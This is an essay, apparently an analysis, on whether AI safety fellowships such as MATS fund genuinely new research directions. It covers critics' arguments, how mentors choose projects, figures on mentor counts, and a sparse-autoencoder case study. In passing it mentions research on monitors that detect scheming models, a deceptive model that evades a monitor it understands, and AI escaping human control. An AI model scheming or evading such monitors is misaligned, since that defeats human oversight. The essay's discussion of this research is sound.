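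In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) and the debate below it, Kidd conceded that the share of MATS fellows with a strong Connector disposition seems to have fallen. He gave no counts, but he thinks their number has generally risen because the cohorts have grown and MATS selects mentors partly for diversity.

One critic in that debate doubted that the types are real or that they capture much of what matters in a researcher. MATS had already said that the types are not strict and that experienced people are often hard to classify. Kidd describes Alex Turner, whom MATS lists as a Connector, as great at both kinds of work. If the critic is right, the number of Connectors in a program is a poor measure of how much it explores. Kidd's argument would still hold without the types, because it depends only on the field having more good untested ideas than people free to test them.

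### More attempts when ideas are scarce

Kidd disagrees that the field lacks good ideas, and lists AI control, scalable oversight, unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) and several other agendas that could make good use of more people. But if good ideas are scarce, he argues in *AI safety undervalues founders*, a "hits-based approach" seems ideal. A funder taking this approach pays for many projects, expecting most to fail and a few large successes to justify the rest.

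The remedies he proposes there are bounties, contests, incubators for new agendas, and AE Studio's program on neglected approaches. None of these is a mentored fellowship like MATS, so his argument supports more attempts in general without settling who should make them. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he said he expects senior researchers to be the main source of new ideas, and that programs like MATS give them people to work on those ideas. He also said that a strong Iterator who dropped everything to look for a new paradigm would be doing harm on the margin, because the central ideas "are still our actual best bets".

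So Kidd wants a wide portfolio with most of its weight in the middle. That is reasonable when nobody knows much, but it involves less exploration than the phrase "100 pies" suggests.

### What a hundred bets are worth

Suppose that each fellowship project has a 2% chance of opening up an important direction. This number is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real one. If *p* is the chance for each project and *n* is the number of independent projects, the chance of at least one success is

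1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each of 100 projects independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A program's organizers could therefore be nearly certain that any given project will fail and still be confident that at least one in the cohort will succeed.

Now suppose the 100 projects form ten groups, and the ten projects in each group succeed or fail together because they rely on the same assumption. The program then has only ten independent chances of success. For the same money, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

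The average number of successes is two in both cases, but with ten groups the program usually gets none and occasionally gets ten at once. This difference should matter even to a patient funder, because ten projects that confirm the same assumption have found only one direction between them. Kidd believes that a few people account for most of the impact in research, and anyone who agrees should want many separate chances at a rare, large success.

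The winter 2024–25 MATS cohort, with its 77 fellows, 38 mentors and five tracks, shows how much the grouping matters. If each fellow had one project, and each separate bet again had a 2% chance, the results would be:

| Which projects succeed or fail together | Separate bets | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | 79% |
| Those under the same mentor | 38 | 54% |
| Those in the same track | 5 | 10% |

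The low cost of fellowships helps a program explore widely only if its projects can succeed or fail independently. The current MATS ceiling for a technical project is about $67,000 in stipends and compute, so ten projects that succeed or fail together would cost up to $670,000 for a single bet. At the same ceiling, 100 projects would cost up to $6.7 million, or about $3.4 million for each expected success. Actual costs may be lower. Kidd said most fellows spent far less than their full compute budgets, even when those budgets were much smaller.

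### How independent the streams are

Kidd's case therefore depends on how far the streams can succeed or fail independently. Some clearly can; for example, MATS has mentors who study whether AI systems might be sentient, and their work doesn't depend on whether interpretability succeeds.

Other streams may have more in common than their labels suggest. MATS would place control measures, monitoring, and detectors that look inside a model in different tracks. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving* (2026), Irving, then chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, said he thinks these and the other main practical approaches to safety could "all fail for the same essential reason".

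Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, analyzed the same problem for safeguards. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, all ten will fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures are perfectly correlated. They compared seven alignment techniques and tentatively concluded that many weaknesses are shared, though with notable variation. Their analysis concerns techniques that fail in use, and a project can teach something even when its technique would fail. Still, if two techniques rest on the same mistaken assumption, the projects to develop them are both likely to disappoint.

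The way MATS chooses mentors could also narrow the range of research directions. Kidd told Into AI Safety that he had set out to understand how Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy), a major AI safety funder, made its decisions, and to build something better. He assembled a committee of the experts whom the funder consulted or would consult. Haimes called this a red flag. Kidd answered that MATS has not consulted the funder on mentors for at least two and a half years, and that the funder trusts its process. That answers the worry about funders dictating research, but if both organizations rely on the same experts, an agenda those experts underrate could miss out on both a grant and fellows unless MATS staff step in.

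For the case to hold, a cohort would need dozens of groups of projects, with each group depending on different assumptions. If each group has a 2% chance of success, it takes 35 independent groups to reach an even chance of at least one success. Mentors would also have to give fellows ideas that they would otherwise leave untested, and somebody would have to recognize a rare success and assign more people to it. MATS could estimate the number of independent groups by asking every mentor, before a cohort starts, what discovery would ruin their projects, and counting the different answers.

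## The case that fellowships mostly extend established work

Kidd's case depends on the projects in a cohort differing in ways that matter, and his critics think most of them don't. They made much of their case in a November 2025 debate below his post *AI safety undervalues founders*. The critics include Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher who mentors MATS fellows; Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that supported MATS in 2022; and Jeremy Gillen, who has worked on agent foundations at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for mathematical research on alignment.

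### Unoriginal work and the wrong problem

People in this debate often conflate two complaints. One is that fellows' work is unoriginal because it adds results to directions that already have plenty. The other is that the work addresses the wrong problem, so even a brilliant result would do little to make advanced AI safe.

One commenter warned would-be founders against starting the fifth evaluations company or the fourth interpretability lab. The commenter thought new types of evaluation were valuable and objected only to people joining work that others were already doing. Gillen objected instead to the problems themselves, writing that MATS had taken on many mentors who work on "useless but easy problems". Even a wholly original experiment on one of those problems would presumably not satisfy him.

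Abram Demski, who mentors a MATS stream in agent foundations, argues in MATS's *Abram Demski* that a safety technique is only as good as the argument that it is safe. He considers experiments a weak basis for such arguments when the subject is intelligent, because an intelligent agent can break a pattern that had held reliably. Even if a monitor catches every deceptive model today, for example, it may miss a later one that understands how the monitor works.

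Publication dates can show whether a fellow's project was new, but whether it addressed the right problem depends on what advanced AI turns out to be like. Someone who shares Demski's doubt about the choice of problem could also count fifty experiments on current models as a single bet that the results will carry over to later ones, while Kidd would count dozens of separate bets.

### Shallow projects

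Ngo walked around the poster session of the most recent MATS cohort and thought that a large majority of the projects were fairly "shallow" investigations. He accepted that deep scientific work is hard to finish in three months, but thought few of the projects seemed to be heading toward such work.

Ngo's argument is the only one in the critics' case based on looking at a cohort's research. He is well placed to judge, but he called his look a quick skim, and he gave no count and no definition of "shallow". Most MATS fellows continue into the extension phase, so many of the posters described projects with most of their time left.

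Shallow work can be new, as when a fellow spends ten weeks on the first crude experiment in an untouched direction. Proving a hard theorem in a mature theory is deep work, but it extends what is already established. Ngo's one example of a fellow attempting deep and rigorous work was Tom Ringstrom, whose core assumptions he thinks are wrong. So Ngo's standard is how hard a fellow tries to understand something, which is different from whether the work is original or addresses the right problem.

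A would-be applicant with no doctorate or coding skills described the same thing. They wanted to think and write about intelligence, with a mentor's criticism, until they found a thesis worth pursuing, but most mentors seemed to want someone to test a very specific hypothesis. This suggests that some people who would do slower work never apply, which statistics about accepted fellows would not show. But one person's search is weak evidence about a hundred mentors, and a mentor might reasonably turn down such an applicant for other reasons.

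MATS could check Ngo's impression with little effort by giving a cohort's research plans, with names removed, to researchers chosen partly by its critics and asking them to rate depth and originality separately. It would need several raters because Baig and colleagues found that researchers often disagree about proposals.

### Careers and legible results

Ngo explains what he saw by saying that fellows' careers benefit most from "legible" projects, which outsiders can easily recognize and credit. A mentor may want a fellow to spend the whole program thinking, but the fellow will soon be applying for jobs. Ngo contrasts this with his own 2017 internship under the researcher Owain Evans, when he spent three months mostly thinking about AI safety and produced some blog posts but nothing very legible. He believes the internship nudged him toward thinking more deeply later, though he says it is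 hard to know how much credit it deserves.

This argument rests on incentives, and there is good evidence that they exist. After the winter 2023–24 program, fellows told MATS that their biggest remaining obstacles to a career in AI safety were funding and their publication record. The pressure begins even before the program, since applicants effectively need some tangible research output to get into MATS, according to The Cognitive Revolution.

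MATS also puts pressure on fellows. It scopes projects on the empirical track, its largest, to produce "concrete artifacts" by the end of the program, such as papers, evaluation suites or software. It also asks theory fellows for papers, reports or formal results by the end, although it expects many to keep refining them afterward. Another commenter thought that fellows skip discussions of AI strategy because they have to compete for extension funding. The competition is mild, since most applicants get an extension, but it may not feel that way to a fellow in week five.

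It's less clear that these incentives favor old directions over new ones. The first experiment on an idea that someone else has only written about can make a very legible paper, often a better one than the tenth experiment. The incentives do penalize work that may produce nothing to show for months, such as finding the right concepts for a problem or trying to prove something that may be false. If Ngo is right, fellows would still try new experiments but do too little conceptual work. A mentor can push against this, as Ngo did in a recent cohort by choosing fellows who seemed happy to sit and think without feeling much pressure to produce.

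### The pull of employers

Habryka's argument is about who gets into MATS. If people treat the program as a hiring pipeline, he says, it will face great pressure to produce what he calls line workers and much less to produce people who can set a direction. The organizations that want machine-learning researchers have the most money, and their jobs attract the most applicants. He suspected that mentors' ratings of fellows had risen because more mentors now wanted little besides machine-learning skill.

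Kidd said this reading of the ratings was basically right. A growing number of MATS mentors care mainly about how well a fellow carries out research, usually in machine learning, rather than how much the fellow knows about AI safety strategy. He considers this "a feature, not a bug", and said Habryka was prioritizing different skills than most of the mentors MATS's selection committee rates highly do.

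Both sides agree that fellowships now select more for execution. In the summer 2026 application data, however, research skills predicted the empirical streams' choices far better than machine-learning engineering did. All the applicants in that analysis had already passed a screen that counted engineering, which would make engineering look less important than it was. Still, mentors would hardly have put so much weight on research if they had wanted only engineers.

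Choosing fellows for their experimental skill leads to unoriginal research only if mentors supply familiar ideas. In a separate discussion that Simon Lermen, a two-time MATS fellow, started soon afterward, one participant defended MATS by saying that most senior researchers have more good ideas than they can carry out. Another replied that this had been true for years, and that the surplus did not help if mentors' ideas came from similar areas or rested on similar beliefs. In that case, the second participant argued, the field would gain a lot from fellows who understood AI safety well enough to work on something else. A third thought that ideas likely to solve alignment were scarce, however many ideas mentors had.

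The second of these answers is the critics' best argument on originality. Kidd's evidence of a backlog at the labs shows that they have many ideas, but not that those ideas are varied.

### Whether the staff can steer

Habryka thinks the biggest problem at MATS is that "approximately no one on the staff is a great researcher", or even attempts the kind of work that the program tries to cultivate. He believes this makes the program much harder to steer. A company that makes something useless eventually loses its customers, but a safety nonprofit has no such market to correct it. Its leaders therefore need their own understanding of the problem the nonprofit is trying to solve, which he thinks they get by working on it themselves.

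MATS partly concedes the premise in *MATS mentor selection*, where it explains why its staff rely on advisors. Habryka doubts that delegation solves the problem, because good researchers aren't necessarily good judges of what the field needs. He says that most of the MATS mentors whose research he admires don't necessarily know what is most important for the field. If he is right, MATS could rely on excellent researchers at every step and still end up with a poor set of directions.

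Gillen has a different objection to delegation. He thinks Kidd's job is to prioritize research better than the field as a whole does, and that deferring to committees makes it easy to avoid that responsibility. He also credits MATS with defending its choices on their merits when challenged, and calls it the most impressively well-run organization he has encountered.

MATS did steer in at least one case. During the winter 2023–24 program, between a third and a half of projects were in mechanistic interpretability, and another participant in Lermen's discussion worried that MATS was sending strong engineers into a subject whose usefulness they couldn't assess. MATS then cut back on interpretability, and this critic's opinion of the program rose, though the critic wasn't sure how the change had come about. A staff without leading researchers can evidently notice that one subject has grown too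 large. Spotting a promising subject that nobody works on is harder, and closer to what Habryka has in mind.

Lermen imagined putting a strong researcher in charge, someone as opinionated as Nate Soares of MIRI, and guessed that this person would remove 80% of the mentors and keep 10 to 20 fellows. He wasn't sure this would work out well. Such a program might produce deeper research on one view of the problem, but it would be a worse testbed because nearly every project would depend on that view being right.

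### Did MATS drop the theorists?

Gillen's sharpest charge was that MATS had "kicked out" nearly all the mentors who were focused on real problems in technical alignment. He soon added that this was low-effort criticism without argument. Kidd replied that the comment referred to two mentors, both well supported by PIBBSS, another fellowship program, and that one of them seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a fellow to train. He called the decision tough and said MATS made it with advice from experts in the mentors' field and feedback from past fellows. He also offered both mentors help with hiring. Gillen confirmed that he meant these cases and said he knew no details.

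MATS named 17 mentors for winter 2022–23. A participant in Lermen's discussion counted six of them as working on the principles of agency: John Wentworth, Vanessa Kosoy, Nate Soares, Vivek Hebbar, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman. None of the six was among the 17 mentors MATS announced a year later.

In May 2024, MATS listed tracks for that summer that included cooperative AI and value alignment but not agent foundations. But the list was incomplete. The cohort grew to about 40 mentors, and MATS's *Matthew Farr* mentions two more mentors who lean toward conceptual work: Sahil K, formerly of MIRI, and Sophie Libkind of the Topos Institute.

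In winter 2024–25, the AI agency track's share of mentors roughly matched its share of applicants. That can't show how MATS treated agent foundations, because only one of the six mentors named in MATS's *AI Agency* worked mainly on theory. That mentor, Michael Cohen, looked for designs in which a superhuman planner would have no reason to escape human control. Andreea Bobu and Andi Peng studied how AI systems learn what people want from their feedback. Max Kleiman-Weiner drew on game theory but described all his work as computational and empirical. Alex Turner and Alex Cloud mainly developed new techniques for training and controlling models, although they also invited fellows to formalize a theory of how values form.

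By 2026, MATS had a separate theory track. In May, MATS listed only one agent foundations stream in that track, Demski's. The autumn list has eight streams, including a second agent foundations stream, Ngo's, on how intelligent agents model, threaten and merge with each other.

| When | What MATS listed | Work on the theory of agency |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2022–23 | 17 mentors | 6 mentors |
| Winter 2023–24 | 17 mentors | None of those 6 |
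| Summer 2024 | 24 mentors in May, about 40 in the end | No track, but at least 2 mentors with a conceptual bent |
| Winter 2024–25 | 6 mentors in AI agency | 1 mentor |
| Late 2025 | 5 mentors in agency | 2 mentors, by a critic's count |
| Autumn 2026 | 8 streams in theory | 2 streams |

The count depends on how broadly a critic defines the real problem. The other theory streams in autumn 2026 include one at the Alignment Research Center, which is trying to explain mathematically why neural networks behave as they do, and one on how AI systems could prove that their outputs are correct. A broad definition would include both. Even under a narrow one, theory of agency has regained a small place at MATS, though its share of mentors is far below the third it had in 2022, when the program was much smaller.

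The lists don't distinguish people who left by choice from those who applied and were rejected. The 2022 cohort is also a generous baseline, because MATS accepted every mentor who applied that summer. Some of the decline happened outside MATS. In a comment on MATS's retrospective of the winter 2023–24 program, Kidd wrote that he would have been excited to see research in "empirical agent foundations" by Hebbar, Gillen and three others continue at MIRI.

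Kidd's general explanation is that mentors and research agendas have moved from theory to experiment. The lists support him, but they fit his critics' account equally well. One participant in Lermen's discussion called the shift a streetlight effect, meaning that researchers look where it is easiest to find something. Whether the field has learned something since 2022 or has just moved to where results come easily depends on whether experiments on current models are the best way to make AI safe. Gillen acknowledges that most of his disagreements with MATS concern things he thinks most of the alignment field gets wrong, so his criticism rests mainly on a view of the problem that he held before looking at what fellows produce.

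Fellowships that move to experiments may still be pursuing new directions. In 2024, Turner's stream advertised its purpose as creating "qualitatively new methods and fields of inquiry", and nearly all its methods were experimental.

### What fellows know about AI risk

Habryka also claimed that by the end of a MATS program, half the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd said this was wrong in his experience. He thought the average fellow was probably spending much more time on experiments, and less on reading about strategy, than three years earlier, and he considered that a good thing. MATS had tried strategy workshops and reading groups many times, but few fellows engaged with them.

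Lermen took part in both the fourth and eighth cohorts, so he could compare them. He called Habryka's claim "sadly somewhat true". Some fellows in the later cohort seemed never to have thought much about the risk, though he believed most were very concerned. When he polled them about Eliezer Yudkowsky's new book on the danger from superhuman AI, a significant minority seemed to have preordered it. He proposed asking applicants basic questions, such as why a system trained by reinforcement learning might start to seek power, and having them answer without the internet or a language model.

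Some participants objected that people who don't believe in a risk can still help reduce it, for example by building good research tools. Others replied that a training program has little control over what its fellows do next, and that if MATS ignores motivation, its fellows will go where the money and prestige are. One defender of MATS partly changed position, accepting that mentors may be short-sighted and choose whoever will get the current project done.

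Ngo is not convinced that concern about the risk, which Habryka emphasizes, is a key quality in a technical researcher. He would rather have people who badly want to understand how intelligence works. Habryka answered that he could become quite excited about a program like MATS with that focus. Both think the current fellows are not ideal, but they would select different people, so MATS couldn't satisfy both with the same entrance test.

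### Average ability and exceptional fellows

Kidd disputed the charge that fellows have become weaker, saying that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, and that mentor ratings, job placements and coding scores had all risen. Habryka replied that the acceptance rate would fall if more people applied for the prestige, whether or not the program still picked the right applicants. Kidd agreed that the rate proves little by itself. The coding scores are also weak evidence of research ability, since they barely predict how mentors later rate fellows.

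Lermen had the impression that quality had slipped slightly. The fourth cohort had more people who impressed him greatly, but also more who were very incompetent. Another participant suggested that early cohorts were worse on average but more varied, and so produced more people at the very top, though this participant called the idea 80% armchair reasoning.

A made-up example shows how both sides could be right. Suppose fellows' research ability follows a bell curve, and a score above 85 marks someone who can open a new direction. If an early cohort averages 50 with a standard deviation of 15, about 1% of its fellows exceed 85. If a later cohort averages 55 with a standard deviation of 10, only about 0.13% do. The later cohort is better on average, but it would have to be about seven times as large to produce as many fellows who score above 85.

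One innocent explanation for a change of this kind is that the first cohorts drew on people who had cared about AI safety for years and had been waiting for something like MATS to exist. As one participant pointed out, most of them had already applied by the time the program grew. Selecting for knowledge of AI risk would restore only part of that early mix. It would affect what a program explores only to the extent that fellows can turn down projects they think are pointless or propose their own.

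## Who chooses the project inside a fellowship

Most MATS fellows have some say in what they work on, but few streams expect them to bring their own research question. In the empirical track, which is the largest, the mentor usually supplies the project.

### What MATS streams offer

MATS listed at least 64 streams during 2026. In 15 of them, the mentor supplies the project, either by assigning it or by offering a list to pick from. In 21, the mentor and the fellow choose together, and in 8, the fellow proposes a project and the mentor helps refine it. MATS doesn't explain how projects are chosen in another 19, and in the last one the mentor may either assign a project or talk through ideas.

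| Track | Mentor supplies | Both choose | Fellow proposes | Unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 11 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 20 |
| Theory | 0 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Governance and strategy | 2 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 17 |
| Biosecurity | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Security and founding | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| All | 15 | 21 | 8 | 20 | 64 |

A stream that appears in several tracks counts once here. MATS had other streams that year, and some of the classifications could have gone either way. For example, a mentor who offers to "talk through project ideas" counts as choosing together with the fellow, but may in practice steer everyone toward a favorite project.

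Among streams with a clear method, the mentor supplies the project in 11 of 14 empirical streams and in none of the 8 theory streams, a difference too large for a few borderline classifications to explain. Experiments on language models need shared code and often a team, so a mentor has good reason to settle the project in advance. Theoretical work includes finding the right way to state the problem, and MATS asks applicants to its theory track for "research independence" because the questions are so open-ended.

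The count is a poor measure of how many fellows work on mentors' ideas, because streams differ so much in size. The megastream and a similar Anthropic stream each include many mentors but count only once, which makes mentor-supplied projects look rarer than they are. But four of the 15 mentor-supplied entries belong to Google DeepMind mentors who will probably offer a joint list. If those four count as one stream, and the megastream and the Anthropic stream together as another, the mentor supplies the project in 11 of the 40 streams with a clear method. Neel Nanda's stream, one of the unclear cases, matters more than most because he has worked with about 60 fellows.

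One DeepMind mentor warns applicants, "you should not expect to work on your own research idea during MATS". Fellows in that mentor's stream work in teams of two or three on a project from a fixed list, with regular deadlines. They make most of the low-level experimental decisions themselves.

Lee Sharkey, who works on methods for reverse-engineering neural networks, takes nearly the opposite approach. According to MATS's *Lee Sharkey*, Sharkey plans to discuss projects with fellows until they agree on one. Sharkey won't tell them which direction to take, believing that people do better research when they want to do it, but would like every project to at least draw on SPD, a technique for splitting a network's parameters into simpler parts that researchers can study separately.

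Gradual disempowerment is the idea that people could lose economic and political influence bit by bit as AI takes over their work. According to MATS's *Policy and Governance*, when people apply to a stream on this topic, they either refine one of three sample projects or propose their own. The mentors expect the best work to come from "self-directed fellows pursuing their own research taste", but they have to approve each project and may ask a fellow to change its scope.

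### The mentor's veto

These streams have more in common than the three groups suggest. At least 6 of the 15 mentors or teams that supply projects will also consider a fellow's idea. Redwood Research assigns projects by default but is "open to getting pitched". Where fellows propose projects, the mentor nearly always sets the subject and has to approve the project. A biosecurity mentor in MATS's *Autumn 2026* offers "wide latitude" and welcomes ideas the mentor hasn't thought of, but wants to be sure each project is useful and viable.

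Only one mentor team, from the investor and grantmaker Halcyon, promises "full freedom", and only to fellows who want to build a product or an organization. The team gives its other fellows the fixed task of matching people in its database with organizations that might hire them.

A fellow can therefore add an idea that the mentor overlooked, but can rarely pursue one that the mentor considers worthless. Letting fellows propose projects would only partly address the critics' complaint that mentors' ideas are too alike. It would widen the range of questions within each mentor's view of the field, but do much less to bring in views that no mentor holds. To bring in those views, a program has to choose different mentors or let some fellows work without a mentor's approval.

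MATS expects fellows to become more independent during the program and to work "with high autonomy" by the extension phase. Most of their time at MATS falls in that phase, so a count of how streams choose the first project understates how much fellows decide overall. But a fellow with a half-finished paper has a strong reason to finish it, so it would be useful to know how many fellows change direction once they can.

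### How Astra and Anthropic match fellows to projects

In Astra's empirical stream, Constellation pairs fellows with mentors at the start and the host organization pitches the projects, so a fellow's options depend heavily on the host. Of the 11 empirical mentors Constellation lists, five work at Redwood Research and two at Truthful AI. The strategy and governance stream seems to leave more of the choice to the fellow, since Constellation looks for people who can handle "difficult and unscoped problems".

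The MATS megastream reverses this order, letting fellows choose among several organizations' pitches before they get a primary mentor. Fellows have a wider choice than at Astra, but their preferences also help determine which ideas get tested. If Ngo is right that fellows favor work that employers will recognize, a strange but promising pitch could attract no fellows. A program could check this by comparing the pitches fellows chose with the ones they passed over.

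Anthropic's fellows also choose from mentors' pitches and help shape the project, within the company's research priorities. Applicants first go through a reference check, technical assessments, interviews and a discussion of research. Those who get in then go through what Anthropic calls a "project selection & mentor matching process". For its summer 2026 cohorts, Anthropic named 15 possible mentors, including Jan Leike, Nicholas Carlini and Ethan Perez, and listed five areas of safety research:

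- scalable oversight
- adversarial robustness and AI control, which covers keeping models safe in unfamiliar or hostile situations
- model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned in order to study how that happens
- interpretability
- AI welfare, which concerns whether AI systems have interests that matter morally

Anthropic ran a separate security program alongside these and told people to apply to only one. Later in 2026 the fellowship expanded beyond safety and security. Two of the tracks for January 2027, reinforcement learning and the performance of machine-learning systems, can serve safety research, but they can also make models more capable or cheaper to run. The total number of Anthropic fellows will therefore be a less reliable measure of safety research from 2027 on.

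A company's priorities can include subjects that few others work on, such as AI welfare. Choosing projects that fit Anthropic's priorities doesn't have to mean joining a crowded field, but it does rule out any direction the company considers misguided.

Anthropic's fellows work mainly with open-source models and public interfaces, not the company's internal systems. This rules out some projects, such as changing how Anthropic trains its largest models. But it also prevents mentors from using fellows for much of the company's routine internal work and makes it easier for outsiders to repeat the experiments.

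### Whether a mentor's project can be new

A fellow who doesn't choose the project can still start a new research direction, and some mentors can offer projects that no fellow could have proposed. Asymmetric Security, a company that responds to real cyberattacks, assigns its fellows their research direction. MATS's *Asymmetric Security* explains that existing benchmarks are unrealistic because most of the relevant data is private. The company has such data, and its fellows use it to build more realistic tests.

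A biosecurity stream at Active Site has a similar advantage. It expects to have detailed data that hardly anyone else has, including participants' chat logs and weekly lab notes, from a 2026 study of how much AI helps beginners with biology. The mentor will let a fellow analyze the data for a project that Active Site has already identified or for one that the fellow designs.

Mentors also use fellows to continue existing work. One stream for 2026 builds on its predecessor's research into black-box monitors, which look for signs of scheming in a model's behavior without access to its internals. The plan is to enlarge the datasets and do more fine-tuning, then probably train an attacking model and a monitor against each other. Everyone in the stream works on parts of the same project, and the mentor advises against doing anything else on the side. The stream therefore tests only one research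 direction, however many fellows join. The mentor still hopes that within a few weeks fellows will understand the project better than the mentor does and have their own vision of where it should go.

Mentors have a reason to give fellows the ideas that are too risky for their own main projects, because they lose much less time if the project fails. It would be useful to know how often they do this. At MATS, a fellow works 40 hours a week and meets the mentor for at least one, so a twelve-week project takes 480 hours of the fellow's time and may take as little as 12 of the mentor's. If the project fails, the fellow has spent the whole program on it and may not have the paper they needed to get a job.

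A considerate mentor may avoid risky projects. One DeepMind mentor proposes projects that seem important and tractable, "to set scholars up for success". This is a good policy for training people, but a program whose mentors all follow it will rarely test ideas that are likely to fail. None of the mentors in the 64 streams describes a project as too risky for their own research. They may still offer such projects without saying so, since telling applicants that a project will probably fail is a poor way to attract them.

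The stream that comes closest studies side channels, which are unintended leaks of information from hardware, such as through its power use. According to MATS's *Systems Security*, the mentors pitch example projects, which fellows can change and pitch back. The team then writes down the problem, a hypothesis and a plan for testing it before the main work starts. The mentors encourage "failing fast and jumping to a fallback project". The written hypothesis makes it easier to tell when an idea has failed, and with a fallback ready, the fellow loses a few weeks instead of twelve. Other streams could copy this with almost no extra work, and it would do more for exploration than telling fellows to be ambitious.

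Published credits reveal little about who had an idea. Anthropic names the fellows and mentors behind some past projects, but not who thought of the research question. For *Subliminal Learning*, a paper on how models pass on traits through seemingly unrelated data, Anthropic lists Alex Cloud and Minh Le as fellows and Samuel Marks and Owain Evans among the mentors. Cloud had already mentored at MATS, so an idea from a fellow isn't always a newcomer's idea.

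The organizers of a pitch session know who pitched each project. If they published this information alongside the resulting papers, anyone could check whether fellows' ideas lead to new research directions more often than mentors' ideas do.

### Protégés who leave their mentors' topics

Research on other sciences suggests that scientists eventually do better when they move away from their mentors' topics. In *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) used academic family trees covering nearly 40,000 scientists and 1,167,518 papers in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. They found that protégés did their best work when they left their mentor's research topics and coauthored no more than a small share of their papers with the mentor.

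The same study found that mentorship was associated with success, including a better chance of producing celebrated research. Uzzi explains in Kellogg Insight, the magazine of Northwestern University's business school, that a protégé should "take their mentor's tacit knowledge, and do something that breaks new ground". This partly supports both Kidd, who argues that newcomers gain from an apprenticeship, and his critics, who worry about those who never move on from it.

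Computer science is the closest field to AI safety with comparable evidence. *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?* (2022) found that graduates who worked most independently of their advisors had also been more independent during their doctorates, and it recommends that advisors encourage independence early. Graduates of the most successful advisors tended to be less independent. The paper calls this surprising, since such advisors should attract strong students. One explanation it offers is that these graduates hope to become the next stars of their advisor's hit topic. Fellowships recruit some of the best-known researchers in AI safety as mentors, so fellows may feel the same temptation.

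But these findings apply only partly to fellowships, because they concern careers, and most of the scientists had years of training before they moved on. A fellow who turns down the mentor's project in week two would miss the chance to learn what the mentor knows, which Uzzi considers the valuable part of the relationship. The evidence is a much better fit for fellows who start with the mentor's project and later move to something else than for those who work alone from the start.

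It's also unclear how much of the success comes from leaving a mentor's topics. Talented and confident people may be more likely both to change topics and to do well. Those who changed topics and failed may have stopped publishing, so a study of papers can easily miss them. *The independence paradox in scientific careers* (2024) warns that moving away from a mentor's topics carries risks, though it also gives the example of a scientist named Levi, whose students moved into different fields and became better known than their mentor. Such examples leave out students who changed fields and did not succeed.

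Fellows who leave a mentor's topic are also not necessarily exploring new directions. A study like this would count a fellow as independent even if they left an unusual mentor to join the most crowded area in AI safety. Staying with a mentor's topic can also be exploratory, since a topic in AI safety may be only two years old and have three people working on it. Continuing with it could open up far more new ground than continuing with a topic that mathematicians have studied for decades.

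MATS has had enough participants for a small study comparing what fellows publish two years after the program with their mentors' work. The study could separate fellows who proposed their first project from those who were given one. If both groups move away from their mentors' research equally often, who chooses the first project matters less than people on either side of this dispute assume.

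## Where research lines pursued by fellows came from

Tracing a fellow's project back to the first publication in its line of work helps show whether the project was new. Fellows worked on several well-known lines of AI safety research, and at least two of these began with a question nobody had published before. New directions are much rarer in a list that also includes a cohort's less famous papers.

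### Sparse autoencoders

When a language model reads a word, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Each number comes from one neuron, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes the model harder to understand. Researchers at Anthropic proposed an explanation called superposition, in which a model can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept has its own direction, a pattern across many neurons, and only a few concepts are active at once.

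A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to separate the concepts again. It rebuilds each list of activations from a large dictionary of directions, and its training penalizes it for using many of them at a time. If x is the list of activations, M the dictionary and b an offset, the autoencoder calculates

c = ReLU(Mx + b) and x̂ = Mᵀc

Here c records how active each dictionary entry is (ReLU turns negative values into zeros), and x̂ is the rebuilt list. Training minimizes

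‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is the error in the rebuilt list. The second adds up the activity of all the entries, so a larger α forces the autoencoder to use fewer of them.

Fellows got the method from *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of Conjecture, an AI safety company. They made artificial data with twice as many hidden concepts as dimensions, and found that a simple autoencoder recovered the concepts. The results on a small language model looked different enough that they wanted more experiments. They published early so that others could start using the method, and *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report* explains that they had little time for it afterward. According to *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, at least three separate efforts,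 including one by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic, reproduced the result on artificial data.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) then applied the method to real language models. Hoagy Cunningham was a MATS fellow and says the program helped greatly. MATS doesn't list his four coauthors, who included Sharkey, as fellows, and two of them had separate grants, so MATS supported only part of the team.

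They worked mainly with two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. To test whether a dictionary entry meant anything, they had GPT-4 describe it from passages that activated it. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the entry's activity on other passages, and the entry's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. In the early layers, dictionary entries scored far higher than the model's own dimensions, random directions, and directions found by two standard statistical methods. By layer 4, one of those methods did about as well, and in the final layer the autoencoder's entries had almost no advantage.

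Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the entries affected the model's behavior. They gave Pythia-410M sentences in which one person hands something to another, and edited its activations to change which name it predicted. This took changes to fewer dictionary entries than components from a standard method. But the dictionaries lost information. Replacing one layer's activations in Pythia-70M with versions rebuilt from the dictionary raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 25 to 40.

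The work needed little computing power, since one training run took less than an hour on a single graphics processor. Conjecture had already published the question, the method and some first experiments, so the direction wasn't new. Cunningham and colleagues also mention a 2021 paper that applied a similar technique to a language model. The project is a borderline extension, because it followed only a handful of experiments in a direction that few people worked on. It fits Kidd's argument well, because the originators had an idea they lacked time to pursue, and a fellow helped test it.

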